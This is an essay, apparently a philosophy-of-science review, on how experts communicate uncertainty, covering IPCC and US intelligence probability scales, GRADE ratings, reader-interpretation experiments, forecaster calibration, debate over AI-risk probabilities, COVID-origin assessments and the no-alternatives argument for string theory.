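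Value judgments are harder to avoid when an official report prescribes the form of the answer. Steele argued in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) that Rudner's conclusion, that scientists must make value judgments, holds for scientists who advise governments, even if they report degrees of confidence instead of accepting hypotheses. Suppose an agency asks advisers to rate a claim as "improbable" (below 0.33), "uncertain" (0.33 to 0.66) or "probable" (above 0.66). A toxicologist thinks the probability is between 0.6 and 0.7 and can't be more precise. Her evidence doesn't settle which word to use, so she has to consider which mistake would be worse. If she were making a private decision, she could act on her vague estimate without choosing a word.

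The Cambridge philosopher Stephen John argued in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* that the IPCC's authors still have to "translate" claims. Betz could answer Steele by asking the agency for a better form, and an adviser who is allowed to write "between 0.6 and 0.7" should write that. But governments want short answers they can compare, and whoever shortens the report has to decide what to leave out.

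### Should experts tell the public everything?

Jeffrey and Betz assume that people are better off when experts tell them how uncertain they are. John doubts this in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, where he uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic duty to be open, transparent, sincere or even honest. His reason is that many people misunderstand how science works, and may lose trust in sound research when they see its ordinary doubts and disagreements. He proposes instead that scientists should avoid "wishful speaking", which roughly means saying things because they want people to believe them.

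Moore (2018) compares this with a survey published in 1961, in which 90 percent of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Moore argues that experts' distrust of the public matters at least as much as the public's distrust of experts. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position.

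John may be right about the effect of openness. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises trust but openness about bad news lowers it, so lying may currently be the best way to increase trust. It proposes teaching people that science is fallible instead. This seems better than lying, because trust that depends on concealment is likely to collapse when people find out what was hidden.

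In *Epistemic risk paternalism*, John (2019) also describes a problem that counts in favour of openness, which he calls "epistemic risk misalignment". Scientists may settle doubtful points by values their audience doesn't share. If the probability that a vaccine is safe is 0.97, an expert who tells parents only that it is safe has applied her own threshold to their children. Parents who would have wanted 0.99 have no way of knowing that hers was lower.

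### What does a bare probability leave out?

Reporting a 0.97 probability that something is safe hides less than reporting that it is safe, but it still hides the decisions that produced the number. Winsberg thinks experts can't fully disclose these decisions, even if they want to. He describes someone who asks an expert whether there is time to cross the road before a truck arrives. The answer depends on when the truck will arrive and how bad it would be to be hit, and the expert may not know how much each affected the answer.

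Winsberg's real example is a model of minimum prices for alcohol in South Africa, which predicted 20,585 fewer deaths over twenty years. The model divided drinkers into five groups by wealth. With ten groups, it could have shown whether the policy takes money from the very poorest people. Someone who cares a lot about that would want ten groups, while someone who cares mainly about saving lives might find five enough. Readers can't learn about this choice from the predicted number of deaths. Winsberg suggests that the public could help scientists make such decisions, but admits that the scientists would have to explain the options and might influence the outcome in doing so.

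Winsberg also says that Jeffrey never claimed that reporting probabilities would make science value-free. At the Australasian Association of Philosophy's 2026 conference, one speaker went further and argued that the support evidence gives to a hypothesis also depends on values. Douglas had denied this, and she seems right. Values can affect which evidence scientists collect and which assumptions they make, but once those are fixed, caring more about children doesn't make a vaccine more likely to be safe.

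Suppose two toxicologists each put the probability that a low dose of dioxin causes cancer in rats at 0.5. One has studied the slides, accepts the 1990 reading of them and can't decide whether there is a threshold dose. The other says 0.5 because he knows nothing about dioxin. A regulator who has to decide today would put 0.5 into the threshold formula in either case. She can't learn from either number how many cancers to expect if dioxin does cause them, or whether the toxicologist would ban it. If she can wait, only the first toxicologist can tell her what to find out next, which is whether dioxin causes tumours only by poisoning the liver.

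## How do experts report confidence, and what do readers understand?

If two toxicologists both give a regulator a probability of 0.5, the regulator can't tell from the number which of them has studied the slides. Some professions therefore have their experts rate both how probable a claim is and how good the evidence for it is. American intelligence analysts began by rating probability, after a misunderstanding over one phrase.

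### A serious possibility

In March 1951 analysts warned the US government that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an essay for the CIA's in-house journal, that a State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording. One had meant odds of 80 to 20, and another 20 to 80. None of the roughly twenty experts who had worked on the draft had noticed the disagreement.

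Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that matched phrases to percentages. He wanted analysts to use "possible" only for events to which they couldn't assign a probability. Many of his colleagues, whom he called "poets", disliked the idea, and the chart never became official. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main publications, according to a later CIA history.

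Analysts now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in 2015 and has since amended. It defines seven bands of probability, each with two permitted phrases. The IPCC has seven main terms of its own. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Kent, 1964 | US intelligence now | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99 | Almost certain: 95–99 | Virtually certain: 99–100 |
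| | Very likely: 80–95 | Very likely: 90–100 |
| Probable: 63–87 | Likely: 55–80 | Likely: 66–100 |
| Chances about even: 40–60 | Roughly even chance: 45–55 | About as likely as not: 33–66 |
| Probably not: 20–40 | Unlikely: 20–45 | Unlikely: 0–33 |
| | Very unlikely: 5–20 | Very unlikely: 0–10 |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12 | Almost no chance: 1–5 | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1 |

An American intelligence analyst would call an event with a probability of 60 percent "likely", while a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale would call it "about as likely as not". The ranges on the American scale meet only at their edges, whereas the IPCC's overlap, with "likely" covering everything from 66 percent up. The American scale has no phrase for 0 or 100 percent.

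The directive requires analysts to explain their confidence in a judgement as well as the likelihood of the event. Confidence depends on the basis for the judgement, including the amount and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

In January 2025 the CIA said it had low confidence in its assessment that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one. "Low confidence" meant that the agency's evidence was weak, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the agency thought a research-related origin unlikely.

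The directive doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. The National Intelligence University, which trains analysts, reports that agencies therefore use the levels inconsistently. The directive is more exact about assumptions, which Duhem would call auxiliary hypotheses. Analysts must distinguish their assumptions from the information they have and from their conclusions. If a judgement depends on an assumption, they must say what would follow if the assumption were false, and where appropriate they should name developments that would change their minds.

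### Evidence, agreement and likelihood at the IPCC

The IPCC assesses research that other scientists have published, and does no new research itself. Its writers follow rules that Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

An author team first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. It then uses these ratings to judge its confidence in the finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence increases with evidence and agreement, but no rule converts the two ratings into a confidence level, and two teams could assign different levels to the same ratings. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports only those two ratings and assigns no confidence level.

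Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, expressed in the terms listed in the table. Authors may base it on statistics, models or a survey of experts. They normally use it only when their confidence is high or very high, and then they needn't state the confidence. Confidence is not supposed to be a probability. Authors may not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know how likely something is. Kent wanted to use "possible" to protect the same distinction between even odds and not knowing. If authors know enough to give a range, such as 90 to 95 percent, they should give it instead of a term. If the evidence is overwhelming, they may state a finding as a fact with no rating, as they did in 2021 when they called it "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the climate.

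The same 2021 report shows why someone might want both scales. Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The report gives a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C, with high confidence in the lower end and only medium confidence in the upper end. A planner who worries about extreme warming can learn from the confidence ratings that the upper end is less certain than the lower end, which the words "very likely" alone would not show.

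The likelihood terms also reflect judgements about models. In the IPCC's 2013 report, 90 percent of the climate models' results for future warming fell inside a certain range. The report called that range only "likely", meaning at least 66 percent, because all the models might share a fault or leave something out. This seems sensible, but a reader who sees "likely" can't tell how much of the doubt comes from the spread of the models and how much from expert judgement of them. The guidance asks authors to explain such choices in a "traceable account" in the chapter behind the summary, where readers can look them up.

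Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes that the IPCC had not updated the rules since 2010, although critics had complained that authors applied them inconsistently and that the scales were hard to tell apart. The rules seem to be unchanged for the seventh assessment, now under way, because the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), prepared for a workshop, still refers authors to the 2010 note.

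Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, who include the 2010 note's lead author, argue in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (2026) that confidence levels too often come from expert judgement that nobody else could repeat. When IPCC authors assess studies of how well past climate policies worked, they want them to start from systematic reviews, long used in medicine, which search for and appraise all the studies on a question by a published method.

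### GRADE in medicine

A group of doctors and methodologists began developing the GRADE system in 2000, and many organisations that write medical guidelines now use it. Reviewers rate how certain they are about the size of a treatment's effect on one outcome, such as how many days a sore throat lasts. There are four ratings:

| Rating | What the reviewers think about the true effect |
|---|---|
| High | They are very confident that it is close to the estimate |
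| Moderate | It is probably close, but could be substantially different |
| Low | It may be substantially different |
| Very low | It is probably substantially different |

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies traditionally starts with a low one. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirectness, imprecision or publication bias. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

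Suppose several randomised trials find that an antibiotic shortens a sore throat by a day. The reviewers start by rating the certainty of this evidence as high. In most of the trials the patients knew whether they were getting the antibiotic, which may have affected what they reported, so the reviewers lower the rating to moderate. The trials were all in adults and the guideline is for children, so they lower it again to low, for indirectness. The estimate is still one day. A doctor who reads "one day, low certainty" knows that the next good trial in children might find something quite different, and can look up the two reasons for the lower rating.

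A GRADE rating is easier to check than an IPCC confidence level because each step has a stated reason. Reviewers still have to judge whether a fault is serious enough to lower the rating by a level. The panel grades the strength of its recommendation separately from the evidence, as strong or weak, based partly on what patients care about.

### What does a second rating add?

Two people can give the same probability but have very different amounts of evidence for it. Suppose one person has tossed her coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads. Another has a bent coin that he has never tossed, and he thinks every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Both give the next toss a 0.5 chance of heads. Each then tosses their own coin ten times and gets eight heads. Her probability of heads rises to 0.503, and his rises to 0.75.

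They could have predicted this. If a person's credence is p, the earlier evidence is worth N tosses, and n more tosses are coming, the typical change (the standard deviation) is:

typical change = √( p(1 − p)/(N + 1) × n/(N + n) )

For her, N is 1,000. For him it is 2, because thinking every bias equally probable has the same effect as having seen one head and one tail. Over the next ten tosses, her credence should typically change by about 0.002 and his by about 0.26. He can't know in which direction, because if he did, he should already have changed his credence.

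The second number matters to someone deciding whether to wait for more evidence, or to someone combining opinions, though it makes no difference to a bet on the next toss. Suppose they have been tossing the same coin, and she made the first 1,000 tosses and he made the last ten. She says 0.5 and he says 0.75. The plain average is 0.625, but weighting each estimate by the evidence behind it gives (1,000 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.75) / 1,012, or 0.503.

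For most claims, experts can't report the evidence as a number of coin tosses. But a toxicologist who gives a 0.5 probability that a low dose of dioxin causes cancer could say how far she expects a particular study to move that probability, for example to about 0.8 or about 0.2, depending on the result. A colleague who had already allowed for the study's likely result, or who thought the study was poor, would expect a smaller change. This is more useful than "medium confidence" because a regulator can also use it to decide which study to pay for. Analysts do something close to this when they follow the American directive and name what would change their judgement.

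The IPCC's idea of confidence is looser. If scientists had robust evidence that an outcome was as likely as not, and agreed on it, a probability of 0.5 would deserve high confidence. But experts don't keep confidence and likelihood as separate as the rules require. Kause (2022) surveyed scientists who had written IPCC reports and found that they gave wider probability ranges for the same likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". Their confidence also depended more on the evidence than on the agreement.

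The scientists may have had a point. Someone who doubts an instrument should give a positive result less weight, and so arrive at a less extreme probability. A reader who sees "medium confidence" should make this adjustment if the authors haven't, but if they have, adjusting again counts the same doubt twice.

Helgeson and colleagues proposed a mathematical model of how confidence relates to probability. Roughly, the same evidence supports a narrow range of probabilities at medium confidence, say 0.4 to 0.6, and a wider one at high confidence, say 0.2 to 0.8. Under the model, people with more at stake should use the wider range. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a philosophical critique, argues that the IPCC couldn't apply the model coherently and that the result might mislead readers. Also, authors usually publish only one range with one confidence level, so a reader who wanted the wider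 range would have to make it up.

### What readers take the words to mean

Official definitions help only if readers know or guess them. The psychologist David Budescu has tested this since the 2000s. In a 2009 experiment, he and two colleagues gave students and other members of a university community sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. The answers strayed well outside the official ranges, even among people who could look at the IPCC's table of definitions while they answered. People's existing views on climate change also affected how they read the words.

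Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), with 25 samples covering 24 countries and 17 languages. The wider survey had more than 11,000 respondents, according to Ho (2017). In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that the public took "very unlikely", which the IPCC defines as under 10 percent, to mean 41 percent on average.

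The 41 percent average could come from nearly everybody answering about 41, or from two-thirds of people answering 15 and a third answering 90 because they gave the chance that the whole sentence was right. Many of the IPCC's sentences with "very unlikely" in them can lead to this second mistake, since they deny one thing in order to assert another. One says, in effect, that natural variability alone is very unlikely to explain the climate of past centuries. Readers have misunderstood in both cases, but in the second the structure of the sentence is more to blame than the phrase "very unlikely".

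More recent experiments suggest that readers' interpretation of a probability term depends on the sentence it appears in. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, asked British adults about simple forecasts, such as one of a flood. On average, participants took "unlikely" to mean 19 percent in one experiment and 24 percent in another, both well inside the IPCC's range of 0 to 33 percent.

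The simplest remedy is to print the numbers in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)". When Budescu and colleagues did this in their international study, people's answers moved closer to the official ranges, and they distinguished better between the terms. Wintle, Fraser and Wills, in *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), tested the American intelligence scale on 924 people in four groups. One group read the phrases alone, the second could click to open the table of definitions, the third saw the range when they hovered over a phrase, and the fourth had the range in brackets in the text. Only the brackets helped much. With them, people's answers matched the official meaning 66 percent of the time, against 32 percent with the phrases alone, so about a third of answers were still wrong even when the range was in the text.

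Another remedy is to define the phrases as readers already understand them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked people what numbers they attached to each probability phrase, built scales from the answers, and found that new readers understood these scales better than the official ones. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let authors narrow a range when the data justify it. If "likely" normally meant 60 to 85 percent, for example, they could write "likely (65–75%)". The IPCC's main likelihood scale remains the one from 2010.

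Two phrases can also convey the same probability but leave different impressions. In an experiment by Juanchich and colleagues, 481 British adults read that a climate outcome was either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". Both groups put the chance at roughly 20 percent. But when a scientist called a temperature rise "unlikely", 48 percent of readers thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22 percent when the phrase was "a small possibility". Participants also saw a graph of projected sea-level rise and chose a value that fitted the phrase. Sixty percent of the "unlikely" group picked a value that none of the models had produced, compared with 11 percent of the other group.

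This seems to happen because "unlikely" draws attention to reasons why something won't happen, as people do when they contradict each other. That is awkward for the IPCC, whose scale uses negative terms for every low probability. Across eight experiments with 4,150 people, the negative terms made readers think that fewer scientists agreed. The effect was weaker when the forecast exceeded what readers expected. In the one experiment that compared several wordings from the IPCC, including a plain "10–33% probability", readers inferred as much agreement from the numbers as from "a small probability". The wording in that experiment didn't affect how worried people were.

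### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Stephen John worries that openness about doubt may weaken trust in sound research. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it does in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and some saw it with a statement that it might be somewhat higher or lower.

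People who were told that a figure was uncertain regarded it as less certain. Their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, and giving a range barely reduced it. An expert who fears losing trust therefore has a reason to give numbers rather than vague warnings, a practice the experiments on misreading also support.

The experiments measured what people said just after reading a news item about an official statistic. They don't show what happens when an agency admits uncertainty year after year, or when its first estimate turns out badly wrong. A small loss of trust may not be harmful either, since people should rely less on a figure that is unreliable.

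Juanchich (2020) compared lists of positive and negative phrases. People found the negative ones more useful for making a decision, but they trusted the positive ones more and put less blame on whoever had supplied the information when a decision went wrong.

### Whose opinion is the expert reporting?

A rating can also be ambiguous in a way that no scale fixes. When an expert says 0.9, she may be reporting what her own evidence supports, or what she thinks after hearing that four colleagues agree. Some writers on forecasting call the first her independent impression and the second her all-things-considered belief.

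Suppose five experts all start with odds of 1 to 1, and each has a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each expert's independent impression is then 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. A reader who multiplies the five ratios gets the correct answer, 32 to 1, a probability of 0.97.

Now suppose they speak in turn, and each treats the earlier statements as independent evidence. The first says 2 to 1. The second multiplies that by her own 2 and says 4 to 1. The third multiplies 2, 4 and his own 2 to get 16 to 1, although the three experts' combined evidence supports only 8 to 1. The fourth reaches 256 to 1 and the fifth 65,536 to 1. The fifth has counted the first expert's evidence eight times, so a mistake by the first would have as much weight in the final figure as all the evidence from the other four combined.

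Real experts don't multiply odds like this, but they do defer to one another, and readers treat "five experts agree" as five separate reasons. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each team member write down an assessment before the discussion, and that the team watch for shifts in people's views during it and allow time to review them.

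Readers of the final report see only the collective rating, though. The American directive instead requires analysts to tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. That preserves some independence, provided the agencies didn't get their opinions from each other.

Evidence can be counted twice even when experts form their impressions independently. If all five experts have read the same study, they can reach the same view without consulting each other, and their five ratios of 2 come from one piece of evidence. The agreement in an IPCC confidence rating has the same weakness. Ten papers that use the same temperature record agree partly because they share its faults, so the IPCC prefers "multiple, consistent independent lines" of evidence. To know whether lines are independent, a reader needs to know what each expert relied on as well as what each concluded.

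Readers who combine several experts' opinions should use their independent impressions, but most people who ask an expert won't combine anything, so they need the expert's all-things-considered belief. Suppose a doctor examines a patient and, on that evidence alone, puts the chance of strep throat at 0.8. Two equally good colleagues have each examined the patient separately and put it at 0.2. If all three started at 0.5, the combined odds are 4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 to 4, so the doctor's all-things-considered belief is 0.2. The patient needs to know that number, but a fourth doctor who wants to form her own view should have the 0.8.

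Reporting both their own view and the blended view serves both people. It also lets experts keep sharing an unusual opinion without acting recklessly on it. This helps everyone else, because if each member of a group reports only the blended view, the group will soon have no separate opinions left to blend.

One objection to reporting both an impression and an overall judgment is that the expert can look inconsistent. The doctor says that her examination points to strep, then sends the patient home without antibiotics. Someone who remembers only the first half will think that she doesn't believe what she says or gave in to her colleagues. An expert could also abuse the distinction by presenting bold claims as "just my impression" and retreating to the more cautious judgment whenever one turns out to be wrong.

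A doctor who gives two numbers won't seem inconsistent or hypocritical if she says which one she acts on and why they differ: "From my examination I'd say 80 percent, but two colleagues disagree, so I put it at 20." Abuse is harder to prevent. When laboratory results come back in two days, colleagues can check both numbers against them, and they will stop asking for a doctor's impressions if those are usually wrong. They can't do this when nobody will know the answer for decades.

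## What can a probability mean for a claim that is hard to test?

A doctor can soon check probabilities for strep throat against test results. No similarly quick check exists for the probability that COVID-19 began in a laboratory, that string theory is right, or that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe this century.

These claims are hard to test for different reasons. A catastrophe from AI would be a one-off future event. Waiting will settle the question, but perhaps too late for anyone to use the answer. The origin of COVID-19 is in the past, and some of the evidence is gone. Many of the first known patients had worked or shopped at the Huanan market in Wuhan. The Chinese authorities closed it on 1 January 2020, and investigators never tested the live wild mammals that had been on sale there. String theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, makes its distinctive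 predictions about energies far beyond the reach of any existing particle accelerator. A later instrument might test it, though nobody knows when.

### Measuring calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time, and the same holds for the other probabilities she gives. We can measure this by grouping her past forecasts by probability and counting how often the events in each group happened. If it rained on 45 of the 50 days when she gave rain a 90 percent chance, and on 15 of the 150 days when she gave it a 10 percent chance, those forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

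So is that of a lazy forecaster who knows that it rains on 30 percent of days and says "30 percent" every morning. He lacks resolution, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) defines as giving higher probabilities to events that occur than to events that do not. The American meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, combines the two:

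Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b × (1 − b)

In this example, b is the share of all events that happened, 0.3. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability she stated and how often the event happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and b. The first forecaster scores 0 − 0.12 + 0.21 = 0.09, and the lazy one scores 0.21, which is worse.

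People can get good at estimating probabilities. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander cites studies in which the best forecasters' unrounded figures were informative. When they said 23 percent, the event happened closer to 23 percent of the time than to 20.

Testing a small probability takes many forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 1 percent chance and none occurs, that proves little, because we would see this result 37 percent of the time even if she were right. If none of 300 such events occurred, we would have reason to think her figure too high (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05).

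In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent. By their calculation, showing with 95 percent confidence that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score.

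The numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, so luck hides the small difference in skill. If both instead answered the same thousand questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1 percent, the exaggerator would expect ten of the events to happen, and about five would. The better forecaster would then come out ahead more than nine times in ten. So we can use a track record to identify someone who exaggerates everyday small risks.

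A good forecasting record may still reveal little about how well someone can predict AI. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, Narayanan and Kapoor would not believe her, because predicting elections is too different from predicting aliens. Some skills probably carry over, such as checking how often similar things have happened. But those skills need evidence, and good forecasters do well at elections partly because they have plenty of evidence from polls and past elections.

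### Should anyone give a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction from AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried using the industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species as reference classes, but neither is much help in judging whether people could control a superintelligent machine.

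Astronomers can justify a probability that an asteroid will destroy civilisation, even though nobody has seen it happen. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can work out how frequency falls with size, and can calculate from physics how large an impact would have to be. No comparable theory exists for AI destroying civilisation, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a number isn't one. A number may also communicate the risk poorly. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15 percent.

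Alexander replies that people who refuse to give numbers still make the same judgements and express them less clearly. Suppose engineers conclude, without a formal model, that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. They would have to say the same about reaching Pluto, and about reaching another galaxy, which would need new laws of physics. More phrases would help only if everybody knew what each one meant. "Five percent" is clearer, and using it doesn't imply more evidence than "very unlikely" does. He agrees that forecasters should hold their probabilities about AI more lightly than those about the weather, but thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

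Complete ignorance doesn't justify a probability of 50 percent, though Alexander argues that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should choose that number. Such a person would also have to give 50 percent each to "AI destroys the world with a virus", "AI destroys the world with weapons" and "AI never destroys the world". Only one of these can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to 150 percent. Alexander is more convincing when he adds that nobody is that ignorant, since we all know that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

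Narayanan and Kapoor's case has a gap too, because they make a probability judgement about the same unprecedented event. They write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk of extinction, and readers can't tell whether "likely" means 55 percent or 95. Their complaint that forecasters don't explain their numbers is stronger, and it applies equally to forecasters who use words.

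They also think forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate, because the logarithmic rule penalizes a forecaster far more for giving a low probability to something that happens than for giving a high probability to something that doesn't. A forecaster who can't decide between 0.01 percent and 10 percent will therefore report something near the top of that range. But if she thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right, her overall probability is about 5 percent (half of 0.01 plus half of 10), so reporting 5 percent isn't exaggeration. Almost all of that 5 percent comes from the possibility that the higher estimate is right, so a reader who disagrees with her needs to know why she takes that estimate seriously.

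### Ranges of probabilities

Some philosophers think that poor evidence calls for a range of probabilities instead of a single number. One of them, James Joyce, argues that people with incomplete or ambiguous evidence should not have a precise credence, even if they could calculate perfectly. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, describes a case that makes this view attractive. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. If you were asked how probable it is that the next item will be toothpaste, answering "10 to 80 percent" seems more honest than answering "54 percent".

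Someone who holds a range of probabilities can still learn by applying Bayes' rule to every number in the range. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 would change a range of 10 to 80 percent to 68 to 99 percent. But a range of 0 to 100 percent would never change, because no finite likelihood ratio changes a probability of 0 or 100 percent. That is a reason not to express ignorance with the widest possible range.

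Elga thinks that ranges lead to bad choices, and offers two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. If p is the probability of rain, the expected gains are:

Bet A: 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6

Bet B: 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4

Anyone with a single credence will accept at least one of the bets. Someone whose credence is a range from 10 to 80 percent has no clear reason to accept either, and according to many theories she may reasonably refuse both. But accepting both would have guaranteed her $5.

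Elga considers several ways for the bettor to avoid refusing both bets. She could bet according to the middle of her range, 45 percent. But then she would have to value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, though she thought her evidence couldn't support such precision. She could narrow her range when she refuses Bet A, but then her opinion about the weather would change although she had learned nothing about it. Or she could resolve to accept Bet B if she has refused Bet A. Elga objects that Bet B offers the same money whether or not she was ever offered Bet A, and money is all she cares about.

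Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people who use ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Carr (2019) proposes that, instead of having a range, a person can be uncertain which precise credence her evidence supports.

Elga's argument seems good against someone who must act on only a range, but it is weaker against an expert who reports a range to other people. If an adviser puts a risk at 3 to 7 percent, a regulator who would act on anything above 1 percent can do so without more detail. A regulator whose threshold is 5 percent also needs the adviser's best single number.

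### Where did COVID-19 come from?

By January 2025, American intelligence agencies disagreed about the origin of the virus. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council had low confidence that people more likely first caught it from an infected animal. The FBI had moderate confidence that a laboratory incident was more likely. The Department of Energy and later the CIA agreed, but with low confidence.

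The split between agencies may be smaller or larger than it looks. Agencies that put the probability of a laboratory origin at 45 and 55 percent will announce opposite conclusions although they hardly disagree, while agencies at 55 and 95 percent will announce the same one. Germany's foreign intelligence service did use numbers, putting the probability of a laboratory accident at 80 to 95 percent in 2020, but the public did not learn of this until 2025.

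A list of conclusions also doesn't show why the agencies disagree. Many of the earliest known patients had links to the market, which is what we would expect if the outbreak began there. But Wuhan also has a major institute that studies bat coronaviruses. Suppose such a cluster has a probability of 0.5 if the outbreak began at the market and 0.02 if it began in a laboratory, which gives a likelihood ratio of 25. Now suppose that doctors found patients mainly by looking for people with links to the market. Searching this way would have turned up a cluster around almost any place they chose, so the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.4, a ratio of 1.5. An analyst with a credence of 0.5 that doctors searched this way gets a ratio of 0.55 / 0.21, or about 2.6.

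These figures are invented, but they show what two analysts could usefully argue about. For example, they could argue about how doctors found the first patients. That question is about hospital records and is easier to answer than where the virus came from, and the answer might change their conclusion about the virus's origin a good deal.

A person who states a probability may not be serious about it if no outcome will ever count against it. In a public debate about the origin, one participant gave such extreme odds that Alexander described them as a kind of trolling. According to the notes on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, the participant later convinced him that the odds were only trolling.

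### Is a lack of rivals evidence for string theory?

Some physicists have considerable confidence in string theory although no experiment has tested it, partly because they have looked hard for another theory that does the same job and haven't found one. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove in *The No Alternatives Argument* that, under certain assumptions, failing to find an alternative is evidence for the theory.

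Their argument concerns whether a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations, and not whether it is true. Theories count as rivals only if they predict different observations. Whether physicists find a rival doesn't depend directly on whether their theory is adequate, but both depend on how many rivals are possible. If there are few, physicists are less likely to find one, and their existing theory is more likely to be adequate. So the failure to find a rival raises the probability that there are few, which raises the probability that the theory is adequate. This holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many rivals, as long as she isn't certain of it.

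The proof shows only that the probability goes up. Physicists might also fail to find a rival because the problem is too hard for them. Suppose a physicist thinks that rivals are equally likely to be few or many, and the problem equally likely to be manageable or very hard. She estimates these probabilities of finding no rival:

| | Few rivals exist | Many rivals exist |
|---|---|---|
| Manageable problem | 0.8 | 0.1 |
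| Very hard problem | 1 | 0.9 |

The failure has an average probability of 0.9 if there are few rivals and 0.5 if there are many, so her credence that there are few rises from 0.5 to 0.64. If she thinks the theory has a 0.6 chance of being adequate when rivals are few and 0.1 when they are many, her credence in the theory rises from 0.35 to 0.42. Her credence that the problem is very hard rises from 0.5 to 0.68, so in this example the failure is better evidence that the problem is very hard than that the theory is adequate. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, and that scientists with different priors will disagree about how strong the argument is.

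van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument* objects that the proof can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without observations in its domain. Tushar Menon argues that the effect is significant only for someone with contrived priors about the number of rival theories. Dawid answers in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the priors needed for a significant effect are plausible in a research field that has been successful.

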